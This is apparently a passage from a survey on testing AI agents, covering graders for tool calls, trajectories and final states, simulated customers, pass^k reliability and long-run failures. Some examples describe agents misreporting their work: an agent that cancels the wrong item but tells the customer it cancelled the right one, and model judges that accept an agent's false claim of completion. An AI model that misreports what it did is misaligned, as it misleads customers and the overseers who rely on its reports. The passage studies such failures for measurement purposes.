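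The test results are also consistent with this explanation. Before training, the model solved 453 of the 507 test tasks (89.35%) at least once in 20 attempts. It could have gained the 9 points, and many more, by solving those 453 tasks more reliably, without solving any new ones.

A smaller model in the same study, Qwen3.5-9B, shows a similar pattern. Training only a small set of added weights raised its score from 19.90% to 41.89% on retail, where it already had some success, but only from 1.15% to 2.36% on bank support and from 2.33% to 3.37% on consulting. This would be expected if training needs existing successes to build on. But because the researchers chose tasks that this model could sometimes solve, its training set may have contained few from the harder domains.

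The best argument that training can produce new abilities is that small improvements multiply. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the whole task in about 35% of attempts. The model could already do every step before this training, but it almost never completed the task. The model's runs also change during training, so a later version can succeed in ways the original almost never would have. Moonshot claims that reinforcement learning across domains gave K3 "compositional generalization", the ability to combine what it has learned in new ways, but the report's summary includes no measurement that isolates this effect.

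Researchers disagree partly because they set different thresholds for what counts as a capability. Those with a strict threshold would call a rise in success rate from 1% to 60% a new ability, while those with a loose threshold would say an existing ability had only become more reliable.

The dispute also applies less to supervised training. A recording from a stronger model can contain actions that the student would hardly ever try, and the student can learn them by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find such actions through its own attempts.

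The 54 Thinkingbox tasks that the untrained model failed in all 20 attempts would make a good test of whether training adds new abilities. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, so researchers would first need to run the untrained model several hundred times on each task. If the trained model then regularly solved tasks that the untrained model had never solved, that would be much better evidence than a higher average score.

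## How are tool calls and multi-step tasks graded?

Testing, like reinforcement learning, requires a grader, which can check individual tool calls, the whole trajectory or the final state of the environment. Each method misses some errors and may reject some good work, so many benchmarks combine them.

### Checking the call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the standard test of tool calls. In their paper of the same name, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain that one obstacle to building such a test was deciding when a call is valid.

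Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces one test item. A player has a die that lands on six 60% of the time, and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model receives a description of a function that calculates binomial probabilities, and the expected answer is

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

BFCL grades many such calls by structural matching. The grader parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a guide to running the test, the grader checks whether the argument names, types and structure fit the function's definition. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, adds that the grader also compares the call with possible answers. This comparison is needed because a call with `p=0.06` fits the definition as well as the correct one. The method takes little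 compute and gives the same output the same grade every time. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for agents, calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used.

Other BFCL items have an execution check, which runs the call and checks the response. This can accept an answer that structural matching would reject. For example, `k=15, p=0.4` gives the probability of exactly fifteen rolls that aren't sixes, about 0.13%, which is the same result as the expected call. But execution checks depend on the services they call. IBM's *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) reports that BFCL's tests of web services were brittle because some services were unavailable or limited the number of calls.

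The two kinds of check can also show different trends for the same models. In *ChatGLM*'s 2024 results, execution scores rose smoothly with model size, but overall accuracy on the leaderboard didn't.

BFCL also tests whether a model declines to call a function when none of the available ones fits. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this "irrelevance" test, which a model passes by making no call, and a "relevance" test, which it passes by making some relevant call. The grader doesn't necessarily check the arguments in the relevance test, so a call that cancels the wrong item, such as a kettle instead of a lamp, could pass.

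The *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* has moved beyond testing single calls, according to the Gorilla project's own software page. Version 2 added data contributed by companies and open-source developers, version 3 added multi-turn tasks, and version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to formats. Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, dynamic decision-making and long tasks.

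In multi-turn tasks, BFCL grades more than the call itself. According to EvalScope, it checks the state after each turn for actions that write or delete something. Tasks that only read information, such as looking up the weather, don't change the state, so the grader checks that the trajectory contains the necessary calls. Redundant calls are allowed, but a turn of more than 20 steps counts as a failure.

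### Checking the trajectory

One way to grade a trajectory is to compare it with a recorded solution. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, object that this can reward following a particular route rather than reaching the right result. Imitation training has the same weakness.

A better approach is to write rules that any acceptable trajectory must satisfy. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates such rules from procedural manuals. Under the manual in its example, staff must check the inventory before ordering hardware. A trajectory that creates a purchase order for a monitor already in stock breaks the rules, whatever else it contains.

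The rules can require a call, forbid one or fix the order of two calls. For the refund, they might look like this:

```
get_policy(topic="cancellation")   before   cancel_item(item_id="A")
no call to cancel_item(item_id="B")
```

A MANTRA rule matches only the arguments it specifies. A rule that requires a call to `cancel_item` without specifying an item would accept a call that cancels any item, including the kettle.

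Anand and colleagues produced 285 tasks in six domains, with some manuals longer than 50 pages. A language model writes the rules, so they may be wrong. To check them, a language model also writes a separate formal description of the procedure, and a logic solver searches for trajectories that satisfy one but violate the other. This wouldn't find a misreading of the manual that appears in both.

Trajectory rules, which check the steps an agent takes, are useful because the final state can't show whether the agent followed the procedure. An agent that cancels a customer's lamp order without reading the policy leaves the same database as one that reads it first. The agent that skipped the policy was lucky that the cancellation was allowed, and it may handle the next customer's order without reading the policy too.

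Some requirements are hard to write as rules, so testers give the trajectory to a model judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) did this for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Government institutes tested two models as agents and two others as judges, in nine languages. The judges received the task, every tool call with its reasoning and result, and the final answer.

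What counts as a pass depends on the situation. An agent passes if it refuses a user's request to commit fraud, but it fails if it refuses an entire harmless request because a file contains a malicious instruction.

Human annotators also assessed the trajectories, and the institutes counted how often the annotators' pass or fail verdicts differed from a judge's. The annotators could consult the judges' evaluations, which may have reduced disagreement. The measure misses some errors, since a judge that mistakes a partly completed fraud for a completed one still gives the same fail verdict as the annotators. Model judges can also accept an agent's false claim that it finished the job.

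### Checking the final state

A state grader compares the final state of the environment with the required result, regardless of the steps the agent took. In τ-bench (2024), for example, the agent talks to a customer under a written policy, and the grader checks the database at the end.

These comparisons can be more or less strict. Let $D$ be the set of changes the agent made, $R$ the changes the task requires, and $A$ the changes it allows, which include all of $R$. There are at least three possible rules:

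$$R \subseteq D, \qquad R \subseteq D \subseteq A, \qquad D = R.$$

For the refund, $R$ contains the cancelled lamp and the $40 refund. An agent that cancels both the lamp and the kettle satisfies the left-hand rule, because it made all the required changes. The other two rules reject the run, because cancelling the kettle wasn't allowed. If the agent instead cancels only the lamp and adds a harmless note to the customer's record, the right-hand rule still rejects the run, although most shop owners would be happy with it. The middle rule accepts it if $A$ includes such notes, but somebody has to decide in advance which extra changes are harmless.

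AppWorld (2024), a benchmark in which agents write code to use simulated apps, takes roughly the middle approach. Li and colleagues say its tests accept alternative solutions and also detect damage to things the user didn't ask the agent to touch.

E-Bench uses the strict approach, which suits tasks with one correct result. It has 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music app and a meeting app. To create a task, a language model with full database access makes the intended change in a temporary copy, and the software records what changed. The tested agent must produce the same change using only the product's ordinary tools. For example, it may be asked to add the unavailable songs in the user's favourites to a playlist, without being told which or how many they are. An agent that reads only the first page of favourites will miss some and fail. The best of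 11 models, Kimi K3, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts.

For code, the usual state check is a test suite. SWE-bench (2024) gives an agent a real problem report from a software project, then runs tests on the code the agent changed. Any patch that makes the tests pass is acceptable, however the agent found it. Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, so a passing patch can fix the reported bug but break something else. Some suites also contain mistakes and reject correct patches.

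State checks don't cover what the agent told the customer, so they would miss an agent that cancelled the lamp correctly but said it had cancelled the kettle. Li and colleagues therefore added rules about the final message to 30 of their 507 Thinkingbox tasks, covering, for example, required disclosures and consistency with what happened. A simple comparison of the first and last states also misses changes that the agent made and then reversed. If the agent cancels the kettle by mistake and then restores it, the final database may be correct, but the customer may already have received a cancellation email.

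### The wrong item, graded six ways

The graders give different results for the refund run in which the agent cancels the kettle but tells the customer that it has cancelled the lamp. The agent looks up the order and reads the policy before calling `cancel_item(order_id="4417", item_id="B")`.

| Grader | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call format | Both arguments are present and have the right type | Pass |
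| Call execution | The function runs without an error | Pass |
| Call compared with a reference | The item should be A | Fail |
| Trajectory, tool names only | The agent looked up the order, read the policy and called `cancel_item` | Pass |
| Trajectory, with arguments | The agent called `cancel_item` for item A | Fail |
| Final state | The lamp is off the order, the kettle is still on it, and the refund is $40 | Fail |

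A model judge may or may not catch the error. The trajectory contains all the necessary information, but the judge has to match "desk lamp" to item A and detect that the agent named item B.

The reference comparison also caught the mistake, so call grading isn't limited to format. But it can pass a run that failed. If the agent correctly names item A but the function times out before changing anything, the call matches the reference even though the lamp is still on the order. A state check would fail that run.

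### Simulated customers

In customer-service tests, τ-bench and several later benchmarks use a second language model as the customer, because the customer's replies depend on what the agent asks and so can't follow a fixed script.

In Thinkingbox, the simulated customer starts with a fixed request and knows other facts that it reveals only when asked. If the customer has a lamp in each of two open orders, the agent won't find out which one to cancel unless it asks. The state check at the end shows whether the agent cancelled the right one. Claude Opus 5 did best of the 18 models tested on Thinkingbox in 2026, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts.

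These customers are cooperative and never change their goal, which makes them easier to serve than many real ones. The simulator can also make mistakes. If it gives the wrong order number, the agent may cancel the wrong lamp and fail because of the simulator's error.

In Thinkingbox, only the agent can use tools that change the database. τ²-bench (2025) lets both the agent and the simulated user act on the environment. This resembles technical support, where the agent can look up a customer's phone contract but only the customer can switch off flight mode. The agent has to explain what to do and then find out whether the customer did it.

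When the simulated user controls some of the tools, the agent has to communicate well to complete the task, a requirement that tests with a passive customer can largely avoid. Failures also become harder to interpret, since the agent may have given bad instructions or the simulated user may have followed good ones badly. Testers can separate these causes by running the same tasks with the agent controlling all the tools. If the agent then succeeds much more often, the difficulty lies in working through the user.

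### Real tool servers

MCP-Atlas (2026) tests agents on real Model Context Protocol servers instead of tools built for the test. These servers have the odd descriptions and messy results that an agent would encounter in actual use, so success on them is more convincing.

But Zheng and colleagues point out that such servers are difficult to reset, which makes them hard to use for repeated tests that change something. According to Li and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, MCP-Atlas neither tracks the state of a backend nor checks for side effects. MCP-Atlas is therefore better evidence about whether an agent can find and use unfamiliar tools than about whether it changes the right records and no others.

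### Stopping when the evidence requires it

Most of these benchmarks reward finishing the task, but sometimes a model should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do so, using 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the stages of a standard method in which later analyses are valid only if earlier checks succeed.

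For example, an engineer must check a measuring instrument before analysing its measurements. The instrument is acceptable if it accounts for at most 30% of the variation in the study and can distinguish at least five categories. If it fails either test, an agent doing this work should stop or take a different route, because conclusions from its measurements would be unreliable.

At each of 40 points in the workflows, Peng and colleagues created some data that passes the check (a "go" decision) and some that fails it ("no-go"). Everything else at that point is the same, so an agent can't do well by always continuing or always stopping. Across 13 models, agents took the right route in 92% of go decisions and 19% of no-go decisions.

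An overall score can hide this weakness. In the full set of tasks, 248 of the 300 decisions are go decisions, so an agent that never stops could get most decisions right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, an average reward of 0.662 out of 1, but made the right choice in only 23% of no-go decisions.

In 272 no-go decisions, the agent reported a diagnostic value that the grader confirmed was correct, but it took the right route in only 71 (26%). This looks like a knowing-doing gap in current frontier models, which the bandit and grid experiments didn't test. But an agent can calculate a value correctly without recognising what it rules out. When Peng and colleagues stated the rules in the instructions, DeepSeek-v4-pro's no-go accuracy rose by 25 points to 44%, so failure to recall the rule was probably part of the problem.

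Agents may also continue because they interpret the request as calling for a complete analysis. Telling GPT-6 Astra that it could stop when justified raised its no-go accuracy from 23% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy on go decisions, where it should have continued, from 82% to 67%. The same permission did not change DeepSeek-v4-pro's no-go accuracy.

Changing course was even harder than stopping. In 18 tasks, the agent needed to take a different route after a check failed, and it completed that route in only 6 of 234 first attempts. In 216 of the 234, the agent calculated how well a manufacturing process met its specifications after its own charts had shown that the process was too unstable for the calculation to be meaningful.

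These figures depend heavily on what is graded. The automatic scorer checks the agent's trajectory and counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. This is harsh, because a forbidden calculation does little harm if nobody uses it. Peng and colleagues therefore asked certified quality-control experts to judge the reports from a sample of runs, without telling them which model wrote each one.

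| Decision | Correct according to the trajectory scorer | Correct according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 90% | 75% |
| No-go | 17% | 50% |

The gap between go and no-go decisions is 73 points under trajectory scoring, which grades the agent's calculations, and 25 points under expert review, which grades its conclusions. The remaining problem is still serious, because Peng and colleagues estimate that agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports for 47% of the no-go decisions they reached, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 61%.

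Agents did much better in a small follow-up with genetics data and a brief that set out the protocol. Three OpenAI models got 62 of 72 no-go decisions right. The subject, the instructions and the position of the decisions all differed from the industrial tasks, so it isn't clear which of these differences helped.

### Full and partial credit

OSWorld tests agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that tasks in the original version took agents fewer than 30 steps on average, while the new ones take more than 250, and most of the new tasks involve at least two applications or services. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, the new version has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure analysed in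 the benchmark, including losing track of constraints or intermediate information and failing to verify the work.

With tasks this long, a simple pass or fail would give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that made a single mistake in the last ten minutes. OSWorld 2.0 therefore has weighted checkpoints within each task. If $s_i$ is the share of the credit earned on task $i$, between 0 and 1, then *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that explore new environments, gives the two summary scores for $N$ tasks as

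$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

The binary score counts only tasks with full credit. An agent that earned 90% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 90 and a binary score of 0.

An early OSWorld 2.0 figure of 20.6% was the share of tasks that another model completed in full, whereas the 72.6% reported for GPT-6 Astra at its launch in September 2026 is a partial score. The two figures therefore don't show that agents became three and a half times as good. On its own, a partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full-completion rate from 0% to 72.6%.

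Some developers report both scores for the same system. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) does so for its larger model, and Steel.dev, an independent tracker, lists both for Claude Fable 5.1 and for Sai, an agent from the company Simular. If $P$ is the partial score and $B$ the binary score, the average credit on the tasks an agent didn't finish is $(P-B)/(100-B)$:

| System | Partial score | Full completion | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
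|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | 62% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% | 41% |

Sai's partial score is only 5 points below Fable 5.1's, but Sai finishes about a third fewer tasks. The two get equally far on the tasks they don't finish. Full completion matters more to someone who wants to hand over a job and not look at it again. The partial score is more useful for tracking progress on difficult tasks, or when a person will finish the work.

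Partial credit can also reward a harmful run. Suppose the refund has five equally weighted checkpoints: the agent looked up the order, read the policy, cancelled the lamp, refunded $40 and left the kettle alone. An agent that does nothing gets 20%, because the kettle is still on the order. An agent that does the first two steps and then cancels the kettle gets 40%, although doing nothing would have been better for the customer.

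Fable 5.1's 77.9% was the highest partial score listed as of September 2026. The developers reported the Fable, Sai and Astra scores themselves, under different conditions. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, and allowed 500 steps. Astra's score comes from the offline subset, which has 82 of the 108 tasks, according to *RSIAgent*.

The step limit alone can change scores substantially on tasks that take agents more than 250 steps on average. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), kept by a company that sells a competing agent, lists partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 under a 150-step limit. But GPT-5.5 used a "batch" tool setting and Opus 4.7 used the standard one. If batching lets an agent perform several actions in one step, the agent can do more within 150 steps, and part of the 26-point difference comes from the tool setting.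 The official leaderboard could settle such questions by running every system under the same conditions, but when Yutori updated its own list on 3 September, the official one had not changed since 25 June.

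## How much does one success show?

Suppose the shop's agent has cancelled the lamp, refunded the $40 and passed every check. By the earlier calculation, that single run rules out only success rates below 5%. If $n$ runs in a row succeed, the lower limit on the success rate $p$ solves $p^n = 0.05$. Three straight successes rule out rates below 37%, and twenty rule out rates below 86%. Ruling out rates below 99% would take 299 successes in a row.

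Those limits apply to one task. A benchmark averages over hundreds of tasks, and the average doesn't show whether the model fails the same tasks every time.

### At least once, or every time

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass^k equals $p^k$.

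pass@k became popular in 2021 in research on code generation, and τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 for customer service.

Testers don't know $p$, so they estimate both measures from $n$ recorded runs, of which $c$ succeeded. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, give the standard estimator for pass^k, and the one for pass@k has the same form:

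$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. Suppose the agent attempts the refund five times and succeeds three times. The five runs form ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain two successes and nine contain at least one, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 36% for pass^2, and on average this shortcut gives too high an estimate. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

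Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of attempts. The steady agent solves the same 60% of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the others. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

| Attempts | Steady: all succeed | Steady: at least one succeeds | Erratic: all succeed | Erratic: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 21.6% | 93.6% |
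| 8 | 60% | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |

If the average success rate is $\bar{p}$, a benchmark's pass^k has to lie between these two extremes, $\bar{p}^k$ and $\bar{p}$. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts on τ-bench's retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 1.9%. So GPT-4o was fairly dependable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

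### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

The largest test of this kind covered here is Thinkingbox, the business benchmark that Li and colleagues also used for training. The requests in its 507 test tasks follow the structure of confidential real support cases, but the five companies and all their records are invented. The policies run from 945 to 3,684 words, and the average task takes 4.4 to 8.8 actions, depending on the company. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model, and a run counted as a success only if it passed every check.

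The counts below come from that experiment, with the tasks sorted by how many of the 20 runs passed:

| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 (31.6%) | 106 (20.9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 (65.9%) | 45 (8.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 (25.4%) | 147 (29.0%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 (80.5%) | 31 (6.1%) |
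| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 (81.9%) | 54 (10.7%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 closely resemble the two invented agents. Their averages differ by less than a point, well within the margin of error, but Astra passed all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 solved 476 tasks at least once, and Astra solved 360.

A shop's choice between the two should depend on what happens after a failure. The shop could try Astra repeatedly on its common requests, hand over the ones it always gets right, and leave the rest to staff. Kimi-K3 would get few requests right every time. But if the shop could automatically check each result and undo failed attempts, Kimi-K3 would eventually get more of the work done.

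Li and colleagues' headline result is that Opus 5 falls from 66.50% on one run to 47.53% on all twenty, and Kimi-K3 from 57.37% to 17.60%. The 17.60% is higher than the 13.4% in the table because they estimate pass^20 as the average of $(c/20)^{20}$, where $c$ is a task's number of successes, so a task with 19 successes counts as 0.36 of a task. They chose this formula because the unbiased estimator gives zero to any task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak models hard to compare. But Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, with no partial credit for the 160 tasks it solved on some runs but not all. That figure is probably a plain count of tasks solved on all twenty runs, in which case it isn't comparable with Kimi-K3's 17.60%. By plain count, Kimi-K3 drops further, to 13.4%.

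Requiring an agent to pass all 20 runs also magnifies the effect of any fault in the test itself. Li and colleagues count API errors and other system failures as failed runs. If such errors occurred in 1% of runs at random, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of the tasks.

The simulated customers are another source of noise. Two model judges checked 19,390 of their replies and flagged 6.33% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers confirmed about half of a sample of the flagged replies. The judges flagged 1.71% of replies in conversations with Opus 5 and 10.35% in those with GPT-5.4, perhaps because some agents ask for details that the customer's script doesn't contain. So part of the difference in consistency between these two models may come from the simulated customers' errors.

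Success also varied a lot by company. Opus 5 averaged 80.71% at the retailer but 49.95% at the hotel chain, where GPT-5.4 led with 68.12%. Kimi-K3 was the best model at the retailer (82.24%) but scored 41.35% at the bank. A model's success with shop orders is therefore weak evidence that it can handle hotel bookings, even though both jobs consist of looking things up and changing records under a written policy.

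### What the failed runs have in common

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four classes by fixed rules. The averages over 14 models are:

| Class | What the trajectory contains | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | A tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover | 79.9% |
| No state-changing action | The agent never made a required change | 2.9% |
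| Incomplete user resolution | The agent made changes but left the customer with an unfinished or contradictory answer | 7.0% |
| Wrong state update | A change went through but the resulting state was wrong | 10.3% |

The first class, which accounts for four failures in five, covers much more than the malformed tool calls its name suggests. In one example, a bank employee with read-only access to a system asked for write access after a promotion. The agent named the right person, system and access level, but the function returned an error because the employee already had access. The call was well formed, and the run belongs to this class because the agent didn't find another way to make the change.

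The order of the rules also matters, because the software checks for "tool usage" first and gives each run only one label. If an agent fails to find an order and then cancels the wrong item in another order, the software labels the run a tool-usage failure, not a wrong update. A separate analysis of 12 models gives an idea of how many database errors this can hide. In 78% of failed runs the database contained a wrong value, in 43% it contained an extra change, and in 25% it lacked a required change, with some runs having more than one of these errors.

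For Opus 5 and Astra, tool usage accounts for 96.4% and 97.0% of failures. The strongest models rarely fail to act or stop early on these tasks. Their failed runs nearly always contain an obstacle they didn't get past, though the rules can't show that it caused the failure.

### Why the second attempt goes differently

E-Bench, the test built on simulated Tencent products, has only three runs per task, but the same pattern appears. Zheng and colleagues report these figures, among others:

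| Model | Average success | At least one of 3 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% |

Grok 4.5 has a lower average than Opus 4.8 but succeeds in all three runs slightly more often. Kimi-K3 leads both columns that measure dependability here, though it did poorly on dependability in Thinkingbox. The two results don't contradict each other, because three runs are a much easier standard than twenty and the tasks differ. But they make it risky to call a model "reliable" or "unreliable" without naming the test.

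Random sampling of tokens is a likely cause of the differences between runs, but not the only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested its effect on OSWorld's desktop tasks, where one strong agent running GPT-5 had solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. They removed the sampling randomness from three smaller open models. The share of tasks solved in all three of three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still failed some tasks that they solved on other attempts.

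Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi 2.5's from 35.7% to 38.2%. Some of the original unreliability therefore probably came from ambiguous tasks, since an agent that reads a request in two reasonable ways will pass on some runs and fail on others. However, they worked from the grading scripts, so the new instructions also included information about the grader that a real user might not provide.

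### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a success rate leaves out most of what people mean by a reliable worker. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same when nothing has changed? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
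| Robustness | Does it cope with changes that shouldn't matter? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds, for example, 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates its successes from its failures. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

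They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions, and also with paraphrased instructions, with altered data formats, and with tool faults injected at a rate of 20%.

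Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but rewording the instructions made many of them do worse.

The overall score is an equal-weight average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging could hide a rare disaster. That seems right, but the other weights seem questionable. Consistency is itself an average of how similar the agent's results, order of actions and use of resources are each time, so getting the same result makes up only a ninth of the overall score. A shop owner probably wouldn't mark down an agent for sometimes reading the policy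 before looking up the order.

The parts also behave differently as models improve. For a task with an observed success rate $\hat{p}$, outcome consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. The steady agent scores 1, the maximum, and so does an agent that always fails. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, though its true consistency is zero. Predictability uses the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Of two perfectly calibrated agents, one that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76 (on a scale where higher is better), while one that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% scores 0.95.

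Most models were also already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. Those two make up two-ninths of the total score, so that part could barely rise however good the new models were. This ceiling partly explains why the score has a shallower slope than accuracy.

The benchmarks are also a narrow choice. The study used 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost 4 percentage points, and it ran each benchmark with only one harness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other harnesses could give different profiles, and that their choice of metrics and how to combine them is subjective.

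In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise another objection to their own conclusion. Reliability could be improving more slowly than accuracy and still be improving quickly. A straight-line projection of the trend they had then would have reached 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe that projection, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

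Newer models give some reason to think consistency is improving. Of the Thinkingbox tasks each model solved at least once, GPT-5.2 solved 10% in all 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 28%, GPT-5.6 Sol 19%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Opus 5 60%. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they couldn't have observed this jump. The evidence comes from one benchmark, though, and Astra's 64% excludes the 147 tasks it failed every time.

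### Longer runs, more chances to fail

If every step of a task succeeds independently with probability $q$, and one failed step ruins the run, an $n$-step run succeeds with probability $q^n$. The length at which success falls to 50% is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-q}.$$

If every step must succeed and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has an even chance of completing a run of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693, so an improvement that looks trivial on a test of single tool calls makes the feasible run ten times as long. Runs must be shorter if they need better than even odds. At 99% per step, a run can have at most 22 steps to keep its success rate above 80%, and only one step to keep it at 99%.

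Real steps aren't independent, however. Agents repair some of their errors, which the earlier "fluency trap" calculation allowed for, and earlier mistakes cause later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the second effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by removing the need to plan. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, they told it which words to look up, and it had to add their values to a running total. Any failure was therefore a failure to execute a plan the model already had.

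Accuracy per turn fell as the runs got longer, and the longer context was only part of the reason. When the researchers planted errors in earlier turns, the models made more new ones. Larger models lasted many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect at the start, but size alone didn't remove the tendency to follow one error with another. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this tendency. The task is far simpler than handling a refund, so it isolates one cause of the decline but doesn't measure how common that cause is in real work.

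When errors bunch together like this, multiplying an average success rate per step can give an estimate that is too low or too high. If the average includes many steps from runs that had already gone wrong, it overstates the risk of error at the start of a clean run. If testers measured it on short runs, it leaves out the later decline in success.

Differences between tasks also matter. Suppose half of a shop's requests have a step rate of 99.9% and the other half 97%. After 69 steps, about 53% of runs would still be on track, close to the 50% expected at a uniform 99%. After 693 steps, about 25% would still be on track, compared with 0.1% at the uniform rate. By then, nearly all the surviving runs would be on the easier requests, which have a low chance of failing at each step.

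Khanal and colleagues tested the effect of task length directly, using 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten open models on the tasks three times in each of two harnesses. In software engineering, the average share of a task completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person is clearly not the only thing that affects how well an agent does. Khanal and colleagues point out that this time can differ widely from the number of tool calls the task needs. For example, merging a pile of spreadsheets is slow for a person, but an agent may be able to do it with one short program.

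They also report that the strongest models had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs, and attribute this to more ambitious strategies. But that figure is weak evidence of how often strong models actually melt down. Their detector looks for a sudden increase in the variety of tools used within a few calls, which could also happen when an agent sensibly tries something new. It would also miss an agent that keeps repeating the same failed call, which is one of the behaviours they define as a meltdown.

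### Time horizons

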